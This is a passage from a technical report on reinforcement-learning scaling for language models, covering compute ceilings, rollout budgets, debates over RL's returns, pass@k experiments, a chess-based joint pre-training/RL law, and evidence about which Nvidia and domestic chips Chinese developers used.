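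The experiments also showed that the ceiling depends on how the developer trains. In one comparison, doing the network's final calculation in 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because small differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them had been disturbing the updates. Larger batches also raised the ceiling. Allowing about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. Other popular adjustments, such as changing how the software averages errors over an attempt, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that did well early had lower ceilings, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs may pick the wrong one.

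Model size mattered a great deal. The mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute, and had a much higher performance ceiling. A developer whose model is near its ceiling may therefore gain more from a better base model than from further RL. Khatri and colleagues did not work out how the ceiling depends on pre-training compute, which a developer would need to know to divide a budget between pre-training and RL.

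### Dividing the sampling budget

A developer with a fixed amount of RL compute must also decide how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured the budget in rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × number of steps

For example, with about a million rollouts (2²⁰) and 32 problems per step, a developer could make 8 attempts at each problem and update the model 4,096 times, or make 512 attempts at each and update it 64 times.

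In about 120,000 H200-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Training with few rollouts per problem improved scores quickly but levelled off early. On a set of 6,000 easy problems, which the base model solved 30–60% of the time, the best number rose as far as 512, and 2,048 brought no benefit over that. With only 500 problems, the best number stopped rising at 256 because the model began to overfit. The number of problems per step mattered less. On the easy set, changing it moved the validation score by 1.9%, while changing the number of rollouts per problem moved it by 9.2%.

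Large groups helped for different reasons on easy and hard problems. On easy ones, they mainly made the model more reliable, so that it more often got four out of four attempts right. On hard ones, which the base model solved at most one time in 16, they helped it find solutions it would otherwise have missed. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of including a success, and a group of 128 has a 72% chance. Still, Cheng and colleagues found that the best group size was smaller for the hard set than for the easy set. Large groups spent too many attempts on problems that the model never solved, and more frequent updates on the solvable ones raised the average score further.

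Counting rollouts leaves out the compute used for updates, although the team reached similar conclusions when it counted tokens. The results also matter for hardware, because all attempts at a problem within a step can run at the same time on separate chips, which need new weights only after an update. With larger groups, a developer sends out new weights less often for the same number of rollouts, which makes it easier to use a separate cluster of inference chips such as H20s, even over a slow connection.

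### Ord's argument about returns

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the most pessimistic reading of RL's returns in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He compared the two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, one for RL compute and one for inference compute. A later version of the charts labels the relative amounts of compute and shows that each chart covers a hundredfold range. Over that range, increasing inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

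The RL line is roughly half as steep as the inference line, so on a logarithmic axis the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. If 100 times the inference compute takes a model from 20% to 80%, RL needs roughly 10,000 times the compute to do the same. Calculating directly from the rise from 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase in RL compute gives about 4,300 times. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times for the same 60-point gain.

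Ord's second check compares how many tokens different models need to reach the same score. o3 needed about a third as many as o1, after ten times as much RL. This fits Ord's rule, under which ten times the RL should be equivalent to about three times the inference (the square root of 10). GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not said that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL, and Ord infers that figure from the reduction in tokens itself.

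Pre-training uses compute far more efficiently than RL in this comparison. Two earlier studies suggested that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute, or one generation of GPT. Doubling the number of factors of ten again, from three to six, implies that RL compute would have to grow about a millionfold for the same gain. Ord connects this with how little information RL provides. When a program marks a long task only as passed or failed, the model gets at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that, on tasks needing a million tokens, RL provides about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. This ratio does not measure the difference in capability gained, because one bit about whether a long plan worked may well be more useful than one bit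 about the next word.

RL was still a bargain while the amounts were small, as the next table shows. It sets pre-training compute at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

Each row has ten times as much RL as the one before and should bring roughly the same gain. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the model had already reached the third row. In October 2025, Ord expected that most companies had one more cheap tenfold increase left. His November revision of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* allowed for a factor of 10 or 100. After that, developers would have to rely mainly on letting models think for longer, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

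Scaling RL beyond parity may still be worthwhile, depending on how much the model is used. Going from the third row of the table to the fourth adds 9 units of training compute. Getting the same gain from inference would mean tripling the tokens, which adds twice the compute the developer already uses to run the model. RL therefore takes less compute if running the model uses more than 4.5 units, or 2.25 times the training total at parity. Ord notes that frontier developers already use more compute for deployment than for training, so a developer with a very popular model might gain from a tenfold increase in RL beyond parity, provided it could get the chips.

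### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, and that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that high running costs will last.

The figure depends on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and better methods could change those slopes. Epoch AI cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which their recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, from the same proportional increase in compute. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

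Doubling the slope halves the number of factors of ten in compute that RL needs for the same gain, so a 10,000-fold increase becomes 100-fold, the same as for inference. But Khatri and colleagues' runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, and their steep curves flatten. In one set of runs the fitted B was 2.01, which means quadrupling compute takes a model from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. That is very fast by Ord's standards, but in the largest run the gain ended at a pass rate of about 65%. OpenAI's much slower climb covers a 10,000-fold range of compute, over which the company may have changed the problems, the software or the length of the attempts several times. The two sets of data are compatible if each change starts a new S-curve, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to test that.

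Epoch AI's main example of falling running costs is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five a year. Epoch AI estimates that running costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. At a factor of ten, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

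This is a good answer to the claim that the burden is permanent, though small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real work. Falling costs mostly benefit developers who follow, including those with fewer chips. They help frontier developers less, because each new level of capability is expensive when it first appears, and a company that wants to lead has to pay that high price with every generation.

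### What the RL-heavy models add

Composer 1.5 is the clearest test of RL beyond parity, because Cursor kept the base model the same. Cursor reports that coding ability on its own benchmark kept rising as it increased RL 20-fold, most of all on difficult tasks, and concludes that developers can continue to scale RL with predictable results. This counts against a strong version of Ord's argument, in which RL would stop producing gains at this scale. It is still consistent with the 10,000-fold figure, because by Ord's rule 20 times the RL should improve performance about as much as 4.5 times the inference, which is a large improvement. Cursor also says the model's thinking stages are critical to its intelligence, which fits Ord's view of where the gains come from.

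As Ord describes, the increase in RL also added relatively little to total training compute. If RL went from about 5% of pre-training compute to 100%, the total slightly less than doubled. Another 20-fold increase in RL would multiply the total by more than ten.

Grok 4 gives Ord somewhat more support. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better overall than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, despite its enormous training run. Weaker training methods at xAI could also explain this. However, xAI reported smooth gains during training, and the model scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, nearly double Claude Opus 4's score.

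For Composer 2.5, Cursor again changed the post-training but kept the same base model. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from 61.7% for Composer 2. That put it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 82.7%. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 averages $0.44 and about 14,000 tokens per task on the company's own benchmark. Heavy RL therefore does not always make a model expensive to run, and Epoch AI's point about falling costs seems to hold for at least some RL-heavy models.

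Cursor, an American company, took an open Chinese model and put most of the total compute into further training. This matters for export controls because a Chinese developer can do the same with any open base model, and would then need chips mainly for the further training, including many rollouts.

Cursor was already training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. One reason to expect this to help is Cursor's finding, reported in Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, that lowering a model's pre-training loss also improved its performance after RL.

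## April 2025 to July 2026: Experiments on what each stage contributes

Cursor's finding that lower pre-training loss leads to a better model after RL suggests that pre-training limits what RL can achieve. Researchers have disagreed about how strict that limit is. If RL only makes a model more reliable at using abilities it learned in pre-training, the gains end once it uses them reliably, and further progress needs a better base model. If RL can also create new abilities, a developer with a modest base model and plenty of chips for rollouts can keep improving it.

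### Gaining on pass@1 but not on pass@k

Much of the evidence compares pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, with pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves A in 20% of attempts and B in 2%. RL raises the success rate on A to 90%. The table shows the average score if RL leaves B at 2% and if it reduces B to zero.

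| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL, B still at 2% | After RL, B at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 46% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 57% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 50% |

RL makes the model about four times as good in either case when it gets one attempt. This advantage disappears with 64 attempts, and if RL has reduced B to zero, the model performs far worse than its base model.

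RL can easily fail to improve the model on a problem like B. If the model makes 8 attempts, all of them fail 85% of the time, which leaves no correct attempt to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same parameters and can make the rare correct approach even rarer.

A user who asks a question once cares about pass@1. In practice, pass@k matters if a program can pick out the correct answer and somebody will pay for k attempts. Researchers also use pass@k to find out what a model can do at all, although with enough attempts even random text would contain the right answer.

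To measure pass@k, they usually generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k of the n attempts, drawn at random, include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

### Base models that overtook their RL-trained versions

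*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) reported the pattern in the last column of the table across mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The paper tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained versions were better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts (k = 128).

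The team also ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and measured both scores along the way, on the competition problems used for training and on similar ones held back for testing.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
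| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, the first 150 steps of RL raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8. The remaining 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4, so by then RL was mostly narrowing the range of problems the model could solve.

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that its starting model had not.

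Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success in mathematics, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The base models overtook the RL-trained ones in the same way in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all its tests.

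By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's outputs scored well above its base model at every number of attempts per problem tested. A developer with access to a stronger model's answers may therefore gain abilities it would struggle to produce with its own RL.

This is strong evidence about the RL runs academic researchers could afford in early 2025, but weaker evidence about what RL can do in general. The 450 steps came to about 460,000 attempts, a twelfth as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at high k, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually overtake the base model. The base model could also already solve two thirds of the training problems within 256 attempts, so RL put little pressure on it to find new methods.

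### Problems that the base model could not solve

Longer training produced the first counterexamples. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a 2025 project by Liu, Diao and colleagues. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares their model with its base on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. On the standard version, the base model solved 14% of problems in one attempt and all of them within 64, so RL had only made an existing ability reliable. On a version with 20 points, the base model solved none in one or two attempts, while the ProRL model solved 88% in one and 98% in two.

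The base model could already solve 10% of the 15-point problems in one attempt, so ProRL had probably extended an existing method to larger cases. ProRL's coverage also shrank on some tasks, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

Other researchers used invented tasks, because nobody knows exactly which problems and methods appeared in a model's pre-training data. One of the first such studies, *OMEGA* (2025), reports that after RL, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but almost always failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. They also scored close to zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

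Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that RL had not taught models to combine skills because the training problems never required it. They invented names for 25 functions that change a string of letters. For example, one removes vowels and another removes repeated neighbours, so applying them in that order turns "apple" into "ppl" and then "pl". They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on single functions until it could apply each one by name. They then trained copies of the model in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

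- RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer combinations.
- RL on pairs reached 64% on new pairs. It also raised accuracy on combinations of three from 5% to about 30%, and of four from 1% to 15%, though the model had never trained on either.
- Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to pairs reached only 15% on new pairs and never passed 2.6% on combinations of three.

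The pass@k results depended on difficulty. On single functions and pairs, RL's advantage shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On combinations of five, it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. A test that mixes easy and hard problems can hide this growth on the hard ones, a problem Yuan and colleagues call the "reranking illusion".

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on pairs of string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basic steps of Countdown. A model that had not learned these steps failed completely.

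One reason for caution is that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 116,000 single-function examples before RL. In more than half of its failures on combinations of three functions, the fine-tuned model ignored the combination altogether. The fine-tuning may have taught it to do this, in which case RL partly restored an ability the original Llama model already had.

Later experiments disagree about how much preparation RL needs. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of calculations with three to five parts, but only if its fine-tuning data had included two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model knew the separate steps. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* similarly finds that RL can build new procedures from simpler ones, but only if pre-training has organised the simpler skills into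 usable routines.

For larger models and real mathematics, the evidence favours training on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that RL on pairs of joined problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on those skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.

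### A sudden success after hundreds of steps

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a task it could not do. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players design factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes, and invented a programming language for the solutions. Before training, the model solved none of the 100 test problems in one family of puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

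Ordinary RL failed because every attempt scored zero. The team began instead by rewarding the share of tests that a program passed, which gave the model some credit for partial solutions. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model was still producing almost no complete solutions. The team switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps the model still solved less than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate rose abruptly to almost 100%.

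Each of those 450 steps used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 346,000 attempts, or 470 per problem in the training set. A developer short of chips could easily have stopped too early.

The base model failed all 12,800 attempts at these puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000, though it could have been above zero. Still, going from that level to nearly 100% is far more than most people mean by drawing out an ability.

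The method did not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model never found a complete solution, even with credit for partial ones. Practice on related puzzles helped only when those puzzles required similar reasoning. In another experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on separate features, such as a moving box or gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path forever.

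Sun and colleagues conclude that RL can sharpen existing skills or discover new ones, depending on how hard the problems are and how developers design the rewards. In mathematics, planning may be the usual obstacle. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Qin and colleagues in which RL mainly helped models carry out solutions to problems they already knew how to approach, while weak planning created a "coverage wall" on less familiar problems.

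Extra training before RL can help a model overcome such obstacles. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reports controlled experiments in which mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike the training data, using the same total compute.

### A joint law for pre-training and RL

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses chess to study how much compute each stage should get, which none of the experiments above shows. Chess models are small enough to train in large numbers, and a program can check every move.

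The team pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of games between people. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they applied RL with chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if the model found every correct move in a puzzle and 0 otherwise. They fitted their law to 36 RL runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, which started from different points in pre-training:

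R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the model's pass@1 after RL, on puzzles of fairly high difficulty.
- C is the compute used for RL, in FLOP, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP.
- N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pre-training tokens.
- L is the pre-training loss, measured on games held back from training.
- f(L) is the score the law predicts when RL compute equals C_ref.
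- g(N, T) is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

The two functions have these forms, in which the other letters are fitted constants:

- f(L) = a + b × e^(−cL)
- g(N, T) = p + q × log₁₀ T + r × log₁₀ N

A lower pre-training loss therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL, and more pre-training tokens make each further increase in RL more productive.

With the fitted values (a = 0.031, b = 130 and c = 12.85), reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises f from 14% to 24%. The fitted q is about 0.017, so pre-training on ten times as many tokens adds about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. Using ten times as many parameters adds 0.4 to 1.4 points, depending on which runs the fit includes.

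Before training the base model, a developer can estimate L from N and T with a Chinchilla law fitted to chess games. The joint law then predicts the final score from model size, the number of pre-training tokens and the amount of RL.

Pre-training loss predicted scores well after RL, and better after extensive RL than before it. The rank correlation between loss and score, which is −1 when the lower loss always goes with the higher score, was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and −0.99 at 10²⁰. The fitted curve explained 70% of the variation in scores just before RL and 98% at 10²⁰ FLOP. More pre-training tokens also went with a larger gain from further RL (correlation 0.84).

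These relationships are probably causal, because Shen and colleagues deliberately varied pre-training and kept the later stages the same. When they predicted each run from the others, the typical error was 1.9 percentage points. When they predicted all the runs with the largest model from the runs with smaller models, the error was 4.8 points, which better indicates the error in forecasts for even larger models.

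The law is a straight-line approximation to the middle of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues proposed, so it has no ceiling and cannot describe very long RL runs. Only the 20-million-parameter runs continued long enough for the team to estimate ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47%. Pre-training loss explained 90% of that variation. At least for this one very small model, better pre-training raised the limit of what RL could achieve.

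### Dividing a fixed budget

For each total compute budget, Shen and colleagues looked for the split between pre-training and RL that gave the highest pass@1.

For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute along the measured frontier rose from 5% at low budgets to 32% at high ones. At low budgets, a weak base model limited RL's gains so much that starting RL earlier wasted compute. As the budget grew, further pre-training brought smaller improvements, and RL became the better use of additional compute.

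This comparison keeps the model size fixed, but a developer with more compute would normally train a larger model. The team therefore used the fitted law to search over model sizes as well. As the compute budget grew, the best model size rose from 50 million to 680 million parameters, and the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% to about 28%. The best number of pre-training tokens stayed close to the Chinchilla optimum for the compute left after RL.

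A 28% share means RL uses about 39% as much compute as pre-training. R1-Zero's RL used perhaps 0.5% as much, and Grok 4's about 100% if xAI was counting FLOP. The exact share matters less than the trend, because a developer could be some way off the best split and still score less than half a percentage point lower.

For pass@16, by contrast, RL left the scores of larger models almost flat or slightly lower, though it quickly improved the 20-million-parameter model's score. Additional pre-training often raised pass@16 more than the same compute used for RL. RL is therefore a good use of compute if the model has to be right the first time, but pre-training is more useful if a program can check many attempts and keep the best, provided there are enough inference chips to generate them.

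### Which moves RL promoted

The team also used chess to see how RL changed the model's choices. For each position, they estimated the probability of every legal move before and after RL by averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning.

If RL only sharpened existing preferences, researchers could reproduce its effect by raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, for example, moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% change to 78%, 20% and 2%. In a 50-million-parameter model after 750 steps of RL, the best single power accounted for only 17% of the change in the move probabilities, so RL did more than sharpen them uniformly.

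On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely moves. On harder puzzles, it more often brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These mistakes help explain why pass@1 could rise while pass@16 hardly changed.

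The 5% threshold matters for the dispute over whether RL creates new abilities. A model that makes a correct move with 4% probability will make it at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, and almost always in 256, so by Yue and colleagues' test it could already find the move. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the model finds the whole solution about once in 16,000 attempts and has only a 1.6% chance of finding it in 256. If RL raises the probability of each move to 50%, the model solves the puzzle in one attempt out of eight.

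RL strengthened individual moves that the base model could already make, and in doing so made a practically unsolvable puzzle easy to solve with a few attempts. This fits both Yue and colleagues' results, which came from problems the base model could often solve, and Yuan and colleagues' results with long combinations. In practice, developers are limited by whether the base model produces each necessary step often enough for RL to reward it.

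RL made the chess models consider more alternatives and better moves, but it hardly changed how far ahead they searched, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

### From chess to frontier models

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters, pre-trained on 70% mathematical and 30% general text. They took 14 versions from between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pre-training, gave each the same fine-tuning on worked solutions, and then applied RL with about 25,000 mathematics problems. On 500 problems held back from training, versions with lower pre-training loss again scored higher after RL, and those pre-trained on more tokens improved faster during RL.

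This makes it less likely that the relationship is specific to chess. But the team varied only the amount of pre-training text, not the size of the model, and did not look for the best division of compute. The 20% and 28% figures therefore come only from chess.

There are good reasons not to apply the chess results to a frontier model. The largest pre-training budget in the chess experiments was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/50,000 of what DeepSeek used for V3. The chess vocabulary has only 81 tokens, and the game requires no knowledge of the world, whereas a language model needs broad pre-training for many tasks that RL on checkable problems hardly covers. A chess puzzle also has one correct solution that a program can verify exactly, which is rarely true of a research plan or a legal argument.

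Returns to pre-training also differ between chess and language. In the chess version of the Chinchilla law, doubling the training text removes about 38% of the loss caused by limited data, compared with about 18% in language, using the exponent Hoffmann and colleagues found. Extra text therefore stops helping sooner in chess, so it could be worthwhile to switch to RL earlier than in language.

Shen and colleagues divided the budget by FLOP rather than chip time, and the two measures give different shares. At the middle of Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges for the two stages, a 28% share of FLOP would take 44% of GPU-hours. Utilisation was even lower in the chess runs. The team reports that 2,000 RL steps with the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 hours of H200 time, which implies utilisation of about 1% even if every response ran to its maximum length.

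A developer with a fixed number of GPU-hours should therefore do less RL than the chess result suggests, though cheap chips for rollouts would narrow the difference.

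## 2025–2026: The chips on which Chinese developers trained

Chinese developers usually have several kinds of chip to divide between pre-training and RL. They may own Nvidia chips from before the rules tightened, weaker ones that Nvidia made for China, and domestic accelerators. They may also have access to newer Nvidia chips smuggled into China or rented abroad. In 2026 the leading Chinese developers seem to have pre-trained mainly on Nvidia chips, some banned from sale to China, and used domestic chips mostly to serve users. Much less is known about the chips they used for RL.

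### Identifying a chip from a model's weights

Developers often don't name their hardware. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For over 40%, it found no public sign of which chips were used in training. Zhipu AI, now also called Z.ai, was the only notable developer whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips.

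In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a way to identify the chips used in training from a model's weights. Kasanmascheff explains the method in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Before training, software fills the network with random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. It splits the job among parallel workers, whose number depends on how many processing units the chip has. With 48 workers, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while with 40 it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Training overwrites most of these values, but a few survive, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text. A seed and layout of workers that together reproduce the surviving values show how many units the chip had. Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the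 H100, H800 and H200) has 132, and its successor, Blackwell, has 148 or 152.

DePue searched about six trillion combinations and then tested the results on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced the surviving values in V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. DePue also tried the method on 24 models with known hardware and identified the hardware correctly every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

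Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that the latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper.

The match identifies the chip that created the starting values. The study, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, says this "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". The inference is reasonable because developers normally create the starting values on the cluster they will use for pre-training. But the method can't show where the chips were or who owned them. It also provides little evidence about RL, which starts from existing weights.

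### DeepSeek

DeepSeek named the H800 as the chip for both V3's pre-training and R1's RL. It has not been as open about V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of the larger model, V4-Pro, as 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and its pre-training data as 33 trillion tokens. By the counting rule:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about three times V3's pre-training compute, and less than the lowest estimate for GPT-4 (1.6 × 10²⁵). The 2,048 H800s that pre-trained V3 could have completed the run in about 160 days at the same efficiency. DeepSeek therefore didn't strictly need Blackwell chips for it, although a company that uses its main cluster for one run for five months has little compute left for experiments and RL.

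DePue estimated that V4-Pro needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. Financial Express puts the cost of some of the clusters in the study at $200–300 million. At about $70,000 per chip, that is roughly 2,900–4,300 chips. If 3,500 chips did the work in 75 days, each would have averaged 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is 43% of an H100's 16-bit peak, a rate a newer chip could easily reach.

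Press reports suggest the same. A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Ríos and colleagues cite other reports that DeepSeek used a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek used the Huawei chips for some of the post-training.

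For post-training, DeepSeek made a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, using supervised fine-tuning and then RL with GRPO. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. The one clue in DeepSeek's report about hardware for this stage is software that exchanges data between a model's experts while the chips go on computing. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Ascend chips but published only the Nvidia version. Compared with a more conventional design, the software sped up ordinary inference by a factor of 1.5 to 1.73, and work such as RL rollouts by a factor of up to 1.96. DeepSeek was thus preparing to generate text on Ascend, and the same software would work both for serving users and for rollouts.

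The evidence that DeepSeek serves V4 on Ascend chips comes from press reports, which Ríos and colleagues also cite. MegaObzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips for inference, all for one data centre.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to train on Huawei's Ascend chips next. According to a report by The Information, summarised in The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was one of the company's biggest strategic bets. Liang expected Huawei to deliver chips between the last quarter of 2026 and the first of 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report, based on industry sources, that the next-generation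 V5 will be the first model to benefit. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes this as a move from inference to full model training.

### Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

On 19 November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), told analysts that the company was training the next generation of its Qwen models on domestic chips designed by its subsidiary T-Head. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* and IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026) both report the remark.

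The statement does not specify which training stage or model Wu meant, or how much of the work T-Head's chips were doing. Qwen4-Max had come out three days earlier, so Wu may have been referring to Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5, which Alibaba (2026) expects to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. T-Head's best chip, the Zhenwu V900, does not enter mass production until the first quarter of 2027, so Alibaba was probably using the M890 or an older chip. Alibaba also serves models on T-Head's chips. According to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*, a system built from M890s already runs models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

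Moonshot's Kimi models provide the best hint about post-training hardware. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights match Nvidia's Hopper chips, but a small part matches the newer Blackwell chips. Moonshot may have added that part to an older model and trained it further on newer chips. *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* (Fernholz) reports that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, citing US intelligence, has also said Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips.

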